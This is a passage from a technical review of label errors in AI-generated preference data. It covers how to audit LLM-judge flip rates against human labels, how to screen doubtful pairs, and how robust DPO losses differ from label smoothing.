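*J-Zero* checked the labels by having Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, compare the two responses in the judge's training pairs. The table converts Claude's verdicts into flip rates and applies them to the 20,000 pairs in the running example.

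| Preferred response | Rounds | Share of comparisons won | Flip rate | Wrong labels in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's, over challenger's | 1 | 87.9% | 12.1% | 2,420 |
| Solver's, over challenger's | later | about 66% | about 34% | about 6,800 |
| Decomposed, over one-shot | 1 | 21.1% | 78.9% | 15,780 |
| Decomposed, over one-shot | 2–3 | below 50% | above 50% | more than 10,000 |
| Decomposed, over one-shot | later | roughly 70–80% | roughly 20–30% | 4,000–6,000 |

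In round 1, 78.9% of the decomposition labels were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. *J-Zero* explains that decomposition helps only once the solver can answer the subtasks reliably. The audit's instructions may also have contributed, since they had Claude mark down answers containing leftover text such as "Subtask 1:", which a weak model could easily leave in when merging. The win rate passed 50% in round 4.

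Because the two kinds of pair have equal weight, about 45.5% of the judge's training labels in round 1 were wrong. *J-Zero* argues that the judge always has a usable signal because solver-over-challenger pairs are reliable early and decomposition pairs are reliable later. But it trained on both kinds from the start, including decomposition labels that were wrong more than half the time and so pushed training in the wrong direction. A developer who audits each kind separately could leave out the decomposition pairs until more than half of their labels are correct.

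The solver-over-challenger labels became less accurate as the challenger learned to write the harder tasks that the method was designed to produce. *J-Zero* attributes this to both models giving weak answers near the limit of the solver's ability, which shrinks the difference between the two answers.

These flip rates depend on Claude's verdicts, which are a proxy. Claude judged each pair in both orders, and the audit dropped ties. Claude had to name a winner each time, so a tie presumably means its choice changed with the order. Dropping ties removes many of the close pairs, where labels are least reliable. If a fifth of the pairs were ties and half of their labels were right, the later solver-over-challenger figure would be 63% instead of 66%.

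Random mistakes by Claude on the remaining pairs would pull the measured rates towards 50%, so the early decomposition labels would be even worse than they appear. If Claude prefers thorough answers, the later decomposition labels would look better than they are.

### The ceiling set by a frozen judge

A policy trained against a frozen judge can learn only the distinctions that the judge makes. Once the judge's scores no longer separate the policy's better responses from its worse ones, they can't guide further improvement. In J-Zero, training may then do harm, because the method rescales each task's scores to a common spread, which gives small, arbitrary differences in score as much weight as real differences in quality.

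To test the effect of training the judge, *J-Zero* froze it or removed one kind of pair. The scores below are averages for the 4-billion-parameter model. Verifiable tasks have answers or instructions that a program can largely check, while language models score the unverifiable tasks.

| Version | Verifiable | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
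| Judge trained on solver-over-challenger pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge trained on decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Freezing the judge lowered the final scores by 1.66 points on verifiable tasks and 4.44 on unverifiable ones. The frozen version performed about as well as the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method improved through round 10. *J-Zero* attributes the levelling off to the solver reaching the limit of what the frozen judge could teach it. The timing would also fit if training the judge had little value before round 4, when the decomposition labels became better than chance.

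The solver scored 19.58 on unverifiable tasks with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge from the same series, above the 16.37 it scored with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. This also complicates the idea of a ceiling, because the larger judge should have done better if general judging ability set that ceiling. Training the smaller judge still raised the verifiable score by 0.56 points and the unverifiable score by 2.75. The scores are reported without error bars, so some of these differences could be noise.

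J-Zero's claim to use "zero data" also needs qualifying, because its judge started as a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already trained on outside preference data. With the judge frozen, the method still gained 7.81 points on verifiable tasks and 6.79 on unverifiable ones, compared with 9.47 and 11.23 for the full method. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such judge, so J-Zero's lead over them does not measure the value of taking labels from how the responses were produced. The comparison with the frozen judge is better evidence of that value.

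The gains also depend on the starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, J-Zero added only 1.89 points on verifiable tasks and 0.35 on unverifiable ones. Much of the larger gain with Qwen3 may therefore come from teaching a base model to answer requests at all.

### When a composed label is valid

Decomposition is easier to analyse when tasks have correct answers. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model answer the parts of a problem, combine those answers into a label for the whole, and fine-tune the model on the result. Their labels are answers rather than preference pairs, but depend on the same assumption as J-Zero's decomposition pairs.

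Write $f^*(x)$ for the correct answer to problem $x$, $\pi$ for its division into parts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, and $A$ for the rule that combines the answers. (In this subsection $\pi$ is a decomposition, not a policy.) The composition is valid if correct parts always produce a correct whole:

$$A\big(\pi, f^*(x_1),\dots,f^*(x_m)\big)=f^*(x).$$

One of their tasks is to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. The model first learns to cross one room, and each round adds another. To make a composed label, the method joins the model's routes through each room with the fixed moves through the corridors. Every route must use the same exits, so joining correct routes always gives a correct full route. On the largest grids in each round, 99.1% of composed labels were correct in round 1 and 93.8% in round 12. When the model labelled those grids directly, every label was wrong.

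Even valid composition produces wrong labels when the parts are inaccurate. A model that solved only 79.9% of single rooms mislabelled 38% of two-room grids in the first round, about the rate expected if errors in the two rooms were independent. Once the grids had 13 rooms, 77% of its labels were wrong.

Composition can also fail when every part is correct. For example, adding 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits gives 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining these results gives 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. When Shin and colleagues joined blocks without checking for carries, 60.9% of first-round labels were wrong. Correct answers to every part would have lowered that only to 60.8%.

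Filtering out sums with a carry between blocks kept label accuracy above 96%. A filter can also leave some kinds of answer without labels. In a task about the longest run of repeated symbols in a string, the labels never contained a run longer than those in either part of the string, and accuracy was near zero when joining the parts created a run three symbols longer.

Shin and colleagues separate these causes by measuring two error rates on the labels that pass the filter. The component error $\epsilon$ is the share of labels with at least one wrong part. The rule error $\xi$ is the share that would be wrong even if every part were correct. The overall error of the composed labels, $\rho$, satisfies

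$$\rho\le\epsilon+\xi.$$

Composed labels are therefore more accurate than the model's direct answers whenever $\epsilon+\xi$ is smaller than the direct error on the same problems. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

When labels come from combining a model's answers to the parts of a problem, a developer can test the method on a sample with known answers. The developer corrects any wrong answers to the parts, combines the answers again and checks the result, and also checks the model's direct answers to the same problems. If the labels are still wrong after the parts are corrected, the combining rule needs repair or a filter. If most errors disappear, the model needs to answer the parts better.

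The accuracy of preference labels depends on how much more accurate the composed answer is than the direct one, as well as on the composed answer's own accuracy. On questions that require several steps of reading, a 2-billion-parameter model's composed answers were 44.8% correct in the first round, against 28.9% for its direct answers. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.2% and 53.2%. If a developer always prefers the composed answer and keeps only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, and if errors are independent, the flip rate would be 33% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger. The larger model's rate is higher because its composed answers, though more accurate, have a smaller lead over its direct answers.

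These flip rates would be lower if both answers tended to fail on the same questions. A large gap in accuracy between the two also lowers the flip rate. In a task that asked for sequences of Bash commands, composed labels were 90.6% correct in the first round and direct labels 7.9%, and the same calculation gives a flip rate below 1%.

Most of J-Zero's tasks have no single correct answer, so nobody can calculate $\epsilon$ or $\xi$ exactly. An approximate test is to have people correct the subtask answers, merge them again, and compare the result with the one-shot response without knowing which is which. If the merged response still loses, the problem probably lies in the decomposition or the merging, since well-written parts can still make a disjointed essay.

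Labels taken from revisions, hints or stronger models need a similar blind comparison. The response the label favours should win more than half the time on each kind of prompt. One hundred comparisons give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a failure like J-Zero's 21.1% but not to tell 48% from 52%.

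## Measuring how often the labels are wrong

People can check labels from any source by labeling the same pairs blind. But people make mistakes too, so the rate at which a judge disagrees with them is not the judge's flip rate.

### Drawing and labelling the audit sample

In the running example, the developer audits 400 of the 20,000 pairs. The developer should draw these at random from the current round's generated prompts, before any filtering. A sample from the seed set would test the judge on prompts closer to its training data and would miss any drift in the generator.

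Two people label every audited pair without seeing the judge's choice, each other's choice or the source of either response. They see the responses in opposite orders, so if both tend to pick whichever comes first, they will disagree instead of agreeing on the same mistake. The 800 judgments take 40 hours at three minutes each.

The developer should then split the results by topic, difficulty, round and reward margin (the gap between the two responses' scores). An average can hide a category whose labels are mostly wrong, as the decomposition pairs in *J-Zero* were at first. But a random sample contains few pairs from small categories. If 5% of the batch is coding, a sample of 400 has about 20 coding pairs, and a disagreement rate of 30% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Taking 100 pairs from coding and 300 from everything else reduces this to 4.6 points. The developer has to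 weight the two groups by their shares of the batch, and the standard error of the overall disagreement rate rises only from 2.3 to 2.5 points.

Oversampling every small group can make the estimate less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points in the estimated accuracy, while sampling each group in proportion to its size gave an error of 2.46 points. The stated confidence does not have to be accurate, because it only sorts the answers into groups. A developer can group preference labels by reward margin in the same way.

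### From disagreement to a flip rate

Let $h$ be the rate at which a person picks the worse response and $j$ the judge's flip rate. If their errors are independent, the share of pairs on which they disagree is

$$d = h(1-j) + j(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad j = \frac{d-h}{1-2h}.$$

Two people with the same error rate disagree on a share $2h(1-h)$ of pairs. In the running example they agree on 74.5%, so $2h(1-h) = 0.255$ and $h = 0.15$. The judge disagrees with a person on 30% of the 400 pairs, which gives

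$$j = \frac{0.30-0.15}{1-0.30} = 0.214.$$

That is about 4,290 wrong labels in the batch of 20,000. Treating every disagreement as the judge's error would have given 6,000.

With $h$ taken as known, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{1-2h}\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{400}} = \frac{0.0229}{0.7} \approx 0.033,$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 15% to 28%, or from 3,000 to 5,600 wrong labels. Estimating $h$ from two people's labels on the same 400 pairs leaves the standard error about the same. If the second person labels only 100 of them, it rises to about 0.039.

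Choi and colleagues derive a more general correction that allows for people accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones at different rates. They also point out that auditing more responses does not remove uncertainty about how reliable the people are. To remove it, the developer needs repeated labels or a set of pairs for which experts have settled the correct label.

### How often people agree

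Agreement on open-ended responses varies widely. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on close to 80% of 300 preference pairs. Three annotators for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, agreed with one another 57.6% of the time on average. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time. The table shows what these rates would mean for an audit of 400 pairs if the judge's true flip rate were 21.4% and all errors were independent.

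| Source of the agreement rate | Two people agree | Implied human error rate | Standard error of the judge's flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | about 80% | 11% | 0.029 |
| Running example | 74.5% | 15% | 0.033 |
| *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | 31% | 0.062 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 33% | 0.071 |

At 56% agreement, the developer would need about 1,900 pairs to match the precision of the running example.

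Low agreement may also reflect differences in taste, in which case $h$ isn't an error rate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences on open-ended prompts, including 25 ratings for each response in its rating task. With 25 people per pair, a developer could tell a 22–3 split from a 13–12 split and count the closely divided pairs separately.

Papers often compare a judge with the majority vote of several people. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority 72.0% of the time, more often than two people matched each other. These rates can't be compared directly with the 70% in the running example, because a majority is usually more accurate than one person. If three people are each wrong, independently, on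 15% of pairs, their majority is wrong on 6%.

### When people and the judge make the same mistakes

The formula for $j$ depends heavily on independent errors. Let $b$ be the share of pairs on which the person and the judge both pick the worse response. Whatever the cause of their errors,

$$d = h + j - 2b.$$

With $h = 0.15$ and $d = 0.30$, the judge's flip rate is $0.15 + 2b$. If the judge's and the person's errors are independent, $b = 0.032$, which gives the estimate of 21.4%. But if both are wrong on 7.5% of pairs, the judge's flip rate is 30%, and if the judge is wrong whenever the person is, it is 45%. All three cases give the same disagreement rate, so a larger audit of the same kind would not show which one holds.

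A bias that people and the judge share also makes people look more accurate than they are. Suppose that on 10% of pairs both people and the judge always prefer a polished wrong answer, and that their errors on the rest are independent. The two people can still agree on 74.5% of all pairs and the judge can still disagree with a person on 30%, but the judge's true flip rate would be 32%, which means about 6,440 wrong labels instead of 4,290.

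*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) compares this problem to assessing a new medical test against an imperfect one. The remedy is a better reference. Auditors who can search the web and run code, as Liu and colleagues' annotators could, are less likely to believe a confident false claim. The developer can also mix in pairs with known answers where the wrong response is longer or more confident. These pairs show how often people and the judge choose the wrong response, but they cover only the biases the developer thought to test.

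### Correcting totals from a small human sample

Recent statistical work uses a small sample of human labels to correct a judge's total. This can show how far the labelled batch misrepresents people's preferences, but it doesn't correct individual labels.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often the longer response is better. Let $\hat p$ be the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer response. Let $q_1$ be the judge's accuracy when the longer response is better and $q_0$ its accuracy when the shorter one is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is also used for medical screening tests:

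$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The length-biased judge is always right when the longer response is better but right only 25% of the time otherwise. It prefers the longer response on 95% of pairs. The correction gives $(0.95+0.25-1)/0.25 = 0.80$, the true share of pairs in which the longer response is better.

The developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from the audit. With 400 correctly labelled pairs, the corrected share has a standard error of about 0.039. Counting how often people prefer the longer response in those 400 pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.020, so here the correction makes the estimate less precise. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and a small $J$ magnifies every sampling error.

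Current judges often don't meet this requirement. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that errs equally in both directions must be more than about 85% accurate before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although the correction removed most of the bias in the judges' win rates. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a judge with a model on MMLU-Pro, and the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 is usually right, so a judge can score well by accepting most of its answers.

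A method called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{batch}} - \hat p_{\text{audit}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of audited pairs on which people prefer the longer response, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's shares in the whole batch and in the audit. The weight $\lambda$ minimizes the variance, so it is near zero for a useless judge. For the length-biased judge, the standard error falls to about 0.018, as if people had labelled about 500 pairs instead of 400. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these estimators in simulations with 20 to 200 human labels and found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen, especially with weak judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines human and judge labels, but uses constrained maximum likelihood.

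Reusing an old audit is risky. Rogan–Gladen allows the share of correct answers to change but needs the judge's error rates to stay fixed, and PPI++ generally needs fresh labels for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The policy is a different model in each round, so the developer should re-estimate the judge's error rates each time.

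### Dropping pairs whose label depends on the order

A developer can remove doubtful pairs before training instead of correcting a total, such as pairs whose label changes when the order of the responses is reversed. One of the two verdicts on such a pair is right and the other is wrong, so the judge's accuracy averaged over both orders is 50%. Removing the pair therefore loses the prompt but little information from that judge.

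Dropping prompts whose verdict changes when the two responses are swapped can remove many of them. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on 534 JudgeBench pairs, and swapping the responses changed between 31.5% and 50.4% of verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

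Many errors also remain after the screen. In Shaik and colleagues' experiment, the judges were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same. Suppose such a judge changes its verdict on 40% of the 20,000 pairs and mislabels 35% of the rest. The screen then keeps 12,000 pairs, 4,200 of them mislabeled. A stronger judge should make fewer errors.

Dropping the unstable pairs also keeps any bias that doesn't depend on order, and can make it more prominent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how much judges' choices depended on which model family wrote a response. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the measured preference was about three times as large as in the main estimate, which counted reversed pairs as zero. Keeping only the stable pairs also changed the mix of judges, because some gave far more stable verdicts than others.

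A developer cannot assume which position a judge favours. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* picked the first response 77.8% of the time, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second when its verdict depended on order. *DIAL* (2026) estimates these order effects separately from each judge's agreement with people, then calibrates several judges on a limited number of human comparisons.

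### Dropping close pairs

A margin screen keeps only pairs with a large difference in score. If the scores are roughly right, it drops the pairs with the least reliable labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people were also more consistent when the judge's scores for the two arguments were far apart.

Label errors do harm mainly on prompts where the policy's responses are similar in quality, which may include many of the hardest prompts. The policy then gets little training on small but real improvements.

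A large margin can also come from the scorer's bias. Suppose a reward model gives padded responses 2 extra points. A padded response that is truly 1 point worse than a short one then scores 1 point higher, so the pair passes a threshold of 0.5 with the wrong label. The same threshold drops a correctly labeled pair of equally long responses that differ by 0.4 points. The audit should compare flip rates in several bands of margin before the developer sets a threshold. If the rate does not fall as the margin grows, the threshold discards data without making the remaining labels more accurate.

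### Dropping pairs on which judges differ

Using several judges removes errors that are peculiar to one of them. How much this helps depends on how often they are wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, summarize this as an effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Their ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

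More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, although they came from different companies. If two such judges each mislabeled 8% of the 20,000 pairs and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 17,060 pairs, and 130 of those labels would be wrong. At a correlation of 0.56, they would agree on about 18,700, and 950 would be wrong. Keeping only the pairs they agree on would then drop fewer pairs, but the screen would lower the flip rate only from 8% to 5%.

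Many judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 classification items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so when all the judges are wrong, they also agree, and the pair passes the screen.

Choosing less similar judges helps. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of open models was only 0.07. They propose a filter that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors. It scores agreement between one frontier and one open judge higher (1.37) than agreement among the three frontier judges (1.19). But the filter needs trusted labels to estimate the correlations, and no single voting rule worked best for every pattern of shared errors. When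 they used a small trusted set to choose the rule, the result was ordinary majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

The running example's 400 audited pairs come from the unfiltered batch, so the developer can apply each screen to them and compare the flip rates of the kept and dropped pairs. If a screen keeps 60%, the flip rate for the remaining labels is estimated from 240 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.04. The developer should also check which topics lose the most pairs, since a lower flip rate may only mean that the screen removed the hard prompts.

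## What random label errors cost, and how to correct for them

Suppose the judge's mistakes in the running example are purely random, so each label flips with the same probability whatever the prompt and responses. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for these errors, but each label still provides less information than an error-free one would, so training needs more labels.

### What flips do when labels are unlimited

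Let $p$ be the probability that a labeller who makes no mistakes prefers response A to response B. If each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the share of labels that favour A is

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, $q$ is 0.74. DPO learns a margin (the difference in implicit reward) of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so the label errors reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05. A still ranks above B, because $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive whenever the flip rate is below one half.

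When the flip rate is above one half, the preference order reverses. A flip rate of 0.6 turns $p=0.9$ into $q=0.42$ and a margin of $-0.32$, and with more labels the policy only learns the wrong order more reliably. A developer who knows the flip rate is above one half can reverse every label. By Claude's verdicts, 78.9% of J-Zero's first-round decomposition labels were wrong, so reversing them all would have lowered the flip rate to 21.1%.

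*ROPO* (2024) proves that flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ shifts the learned preference $q$ from the true preference $p$ by $2\varepsilon\,|p-\tfrac12|$. The shift is zero for evenly matched pairs and largest for clear-cut ones. Since $q$ can't exceed $1-\varepsilon$, the learned margin can't exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, however much better one response is. At a flip rate of 0.2, that limit is 1.39.

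This may hardly matter to the trained policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1.05 gives the better one odds of about 35,000 to 1. The true margin would give 3.5 billion to 1, but users would not notice the difference. With $\beta=1$, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.8 to 1, and users might notice that. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that any reward function that ranks responses in the true order produces a policy with higher true reward than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy can produce every response and the responses are not all equally good. Improving on the reference policy is a weaker guarantee than a small suboptimality gap.

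Flips can also reverse the order of two responses when the data compare them only indirectly. Suppose A is 4 better than C, B is 1.5 better than D, and D is 1.5 better than C, so A is 1 better than B. If the data contain only those three comparisons and the flip rate is 0.2, DPO learns a margin of 1.32 for A over C. It learns 0.80 for each of the two smaller steps, which puts B 1.61 above C and therefore above A. The order reverses because flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. This can't happen within a prompt that has a single pair, as in the running example, but it can when a loop compares several responses to each prompt without comparing every pair.

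### The bound for a finite batch

Chowdhury and colleagues prove how fast the suboptimality gap shrinks with the number of labelled pairs $n$. For a policy trained with their corrected loss, and with good coverage, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of adjustable weights in the policy. The coverage factor $\kappa$ compares how much responses vary along each feature under the policies that training could reach with how much they vary under the reference policy that produced the pairs. If the reference policy's responses never vary along some feature that matters, $\kappa$ is infinite. The curvature factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that training can reach. When margins are large, $\gamma$ is tiny, because a preference of 99.9% and one of 99.99%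 produce almost the same labels.

The theorem assumes that labels flip independently at a single known rate, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy generates both responses. It also assumes a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing term, roughly as if training changed only the last layer of the network. For a full neural policy, the bound on the error in the weights includes a term that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

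The bound is also far too loose to predict an actual gap. If $\beta=0.1$ and the policy's unnormalized scores stay between $-10$ and $10$, then $\gamma$ is about 0.018 and $1/(\gamma\beta)$ is about 570. With 4,096 weights and 20,000 pairs, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.45. Even with clean labels and perfect coverage, the bound is in the hundreds, while the reward might run from 0 to 1. The bound is useful only for comparing flip rates, since changing only the flip rate affects only the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

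### How many clean pairs a noisy batch is worth

To keep the bound fixed as $\varepsilon$ rises, $n$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The table applies this factor to a batch of 20,000.

| Flip rate | Increase in the bound | Sample multiplier | Clean pairs that 20,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 12,800 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 7,200 |
| 0.214 (running example) | 1.75 | 3.1 | 6,500 |
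| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 3,200 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 800 |

The audit's 95% interval for the judge's flip rate ran from about 15% to 28%, so the 20,000 pairs are worth between 9,800 clean pairs (at 15%) and 3,900 (at 28%). Improving the judge can be cheaper than labelling more pairs. Lowering the flip rate from 21.4% to 15% would help as much as labelling another 10,000 pairs with the current judge.

A ratio of upper bounds need not equal the ratio of labels actually needed, but a direct calculation gives similar figures. Suppose a developer collects repeated independent labels on one pair until the majority is two standard errors from an even split. If people prefer the better response 55% of the time, this takes about 400 labels without flips and 1,110 with a flip rate of 0.2, or 2.8 times as many. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the same flip rate raises the number from 2 or 3 to about 13,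 nearly six times as many. The multiplier is therefore accurate for close pairs but too low for clear-cut ones, which need few labels anyway.

We can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to screen pairs. In the order-swap illustration, the screen kept 12,000 pairs with a flip rate of 35%, which are equivalent to 1,080 clean pairs. The unscreened batch also includes the other 8,000 pairs, whose labels are coin flips, so its flip rate is 41%. If every pair gets equal weight, that batch is equivalent to only about 650 clean pairs. In general, a screen helps if the share of pairs it keeps, multiplied by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ for those pairs, exceeds $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ for the whole batch. This comparison accounts only for random errors, not for any loss of coverage.

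Some tasks have labels to spare. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study the share of new pairs that a policy ranks wrongly after a limited number of training steps. In their model, the embeddings (the network's internal vectors) of examples with opposite preferences form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of wrong rankings stays near zero until the flip rate comes within a distance of the order of

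$$\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

of one half, where $c$ measures how tight the clusters are. Ignoring the unknown constant, 20,000 pairs would tolerate flip rates up to about 43% with $c=1$ but only 12% with $c=1/8$. When the data are less well separated, the number of pairs needed again grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

Im and Li's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B matched their theory. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on statements about acausal trade, where the clusters were far apart, than on statements about removing safety precautions, where they were closer. An instruction-tuned version separated the clusters more and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both. A developer can measure this separation before training. But Im and Li's theory concerns a choice between two single tokens, and long responses to open-ended prompts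 may separate much less cleanly.

### Two losses that differ by a sign

With a known flip rate, the developer can build a loss whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. Write $L_+$ for the DPO loss when the label is correct and $L_-$ for the loss when it is reversed. Now give each observed pair the loss $a$ times its DPO loss as labelled plus $b$ times its DPO loss with the label reversed. The average over flips is

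$$(1-\varepsilon)(aL_+ + bL_-)+\varepsilon(aL_- + bL_+).$$

For this to equal $L_+$, the coefficient of $L_+$ has to be 1 and that of $L_-$ has to be 0:

$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon a=0.$$

Solving gives $a=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and $b=-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is the robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w\succ y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l\succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

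Label smoothing, which SPA applies to its least confident pairs and practitioners call conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w\succ y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l\succ y_w).$$

The sign changes what the policy learns. For the pair with a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, with unlimited data, plain DPO learns a margin of 1.05 and the robust loss recovers the true 2.20. Smoothing makes the shrinkage worse because it mixes in the reverse label a second time, which lowers the preference from 0.74 to 0.644 and the margin from 1.05 to 0.59.

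The two losses are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the smoothing formula under the robust method's name. A developer should check the sign in the code before using a library's "robust" option.

Smoothing does limit overconfidence, which matters because each pair usually has only one label. The DPO gradient weights each pair by the probability the policy gives to the opposite label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the robust loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to that weight and smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$. When the policy gives a label 90% probability and the flip rate is 0.2, the weight is 0.10 for plain DPO, 0.43 for the robust loss and $-0.10$ for smoothing. At that point, smoothing pushes the margin back down, while the robust loss keeps pushing it up, whether the label is right or wrong.

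The robust loss on a single pair has no minimum, so a network flexible enough to memorize individual labels can keep lowering it by becoming more certain of all of them. The proof avoids this by bounding the policy's weights, and in practice early stopping has to prevent it. The correction is also noisy. At a margin of 2.2, random flips give the loss on one pair a standard deviation of 1.5 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5.4 at 0.4, compared with a clean loss of 0.1 for a correct label. These fluctuations average out over many pairs, so a high flip rate requires a large batch even with the correct loss.

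### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the two losses on film reviews from IMDb. The task for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, was to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the ground-truth reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, the mean reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the robust loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels.

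By the sample multiplier, those 10,000 pairs were equivalent to about 400 clean ones. Since a reward of 0.99 leaves no room to improve, matching the clean result probably means that 400 clean pairs are enough to teach positive sentiment. The robust loss was also given the exact flip rate. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, smoothing did help, scoring 0.87 against 0.78 for the uncorrected method, but the robust loss again did best at 0.94.

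Later tests used larger models. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. In the table, a score of 2 means all wins, 1 means as many wins as losses, and 0 means all losses. Dr. DPO optimizes for the worst case over a range of possible data distributions. The last row is Qu and colleagues' own method.

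| Method | Summaries: 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue: 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Robust loss | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
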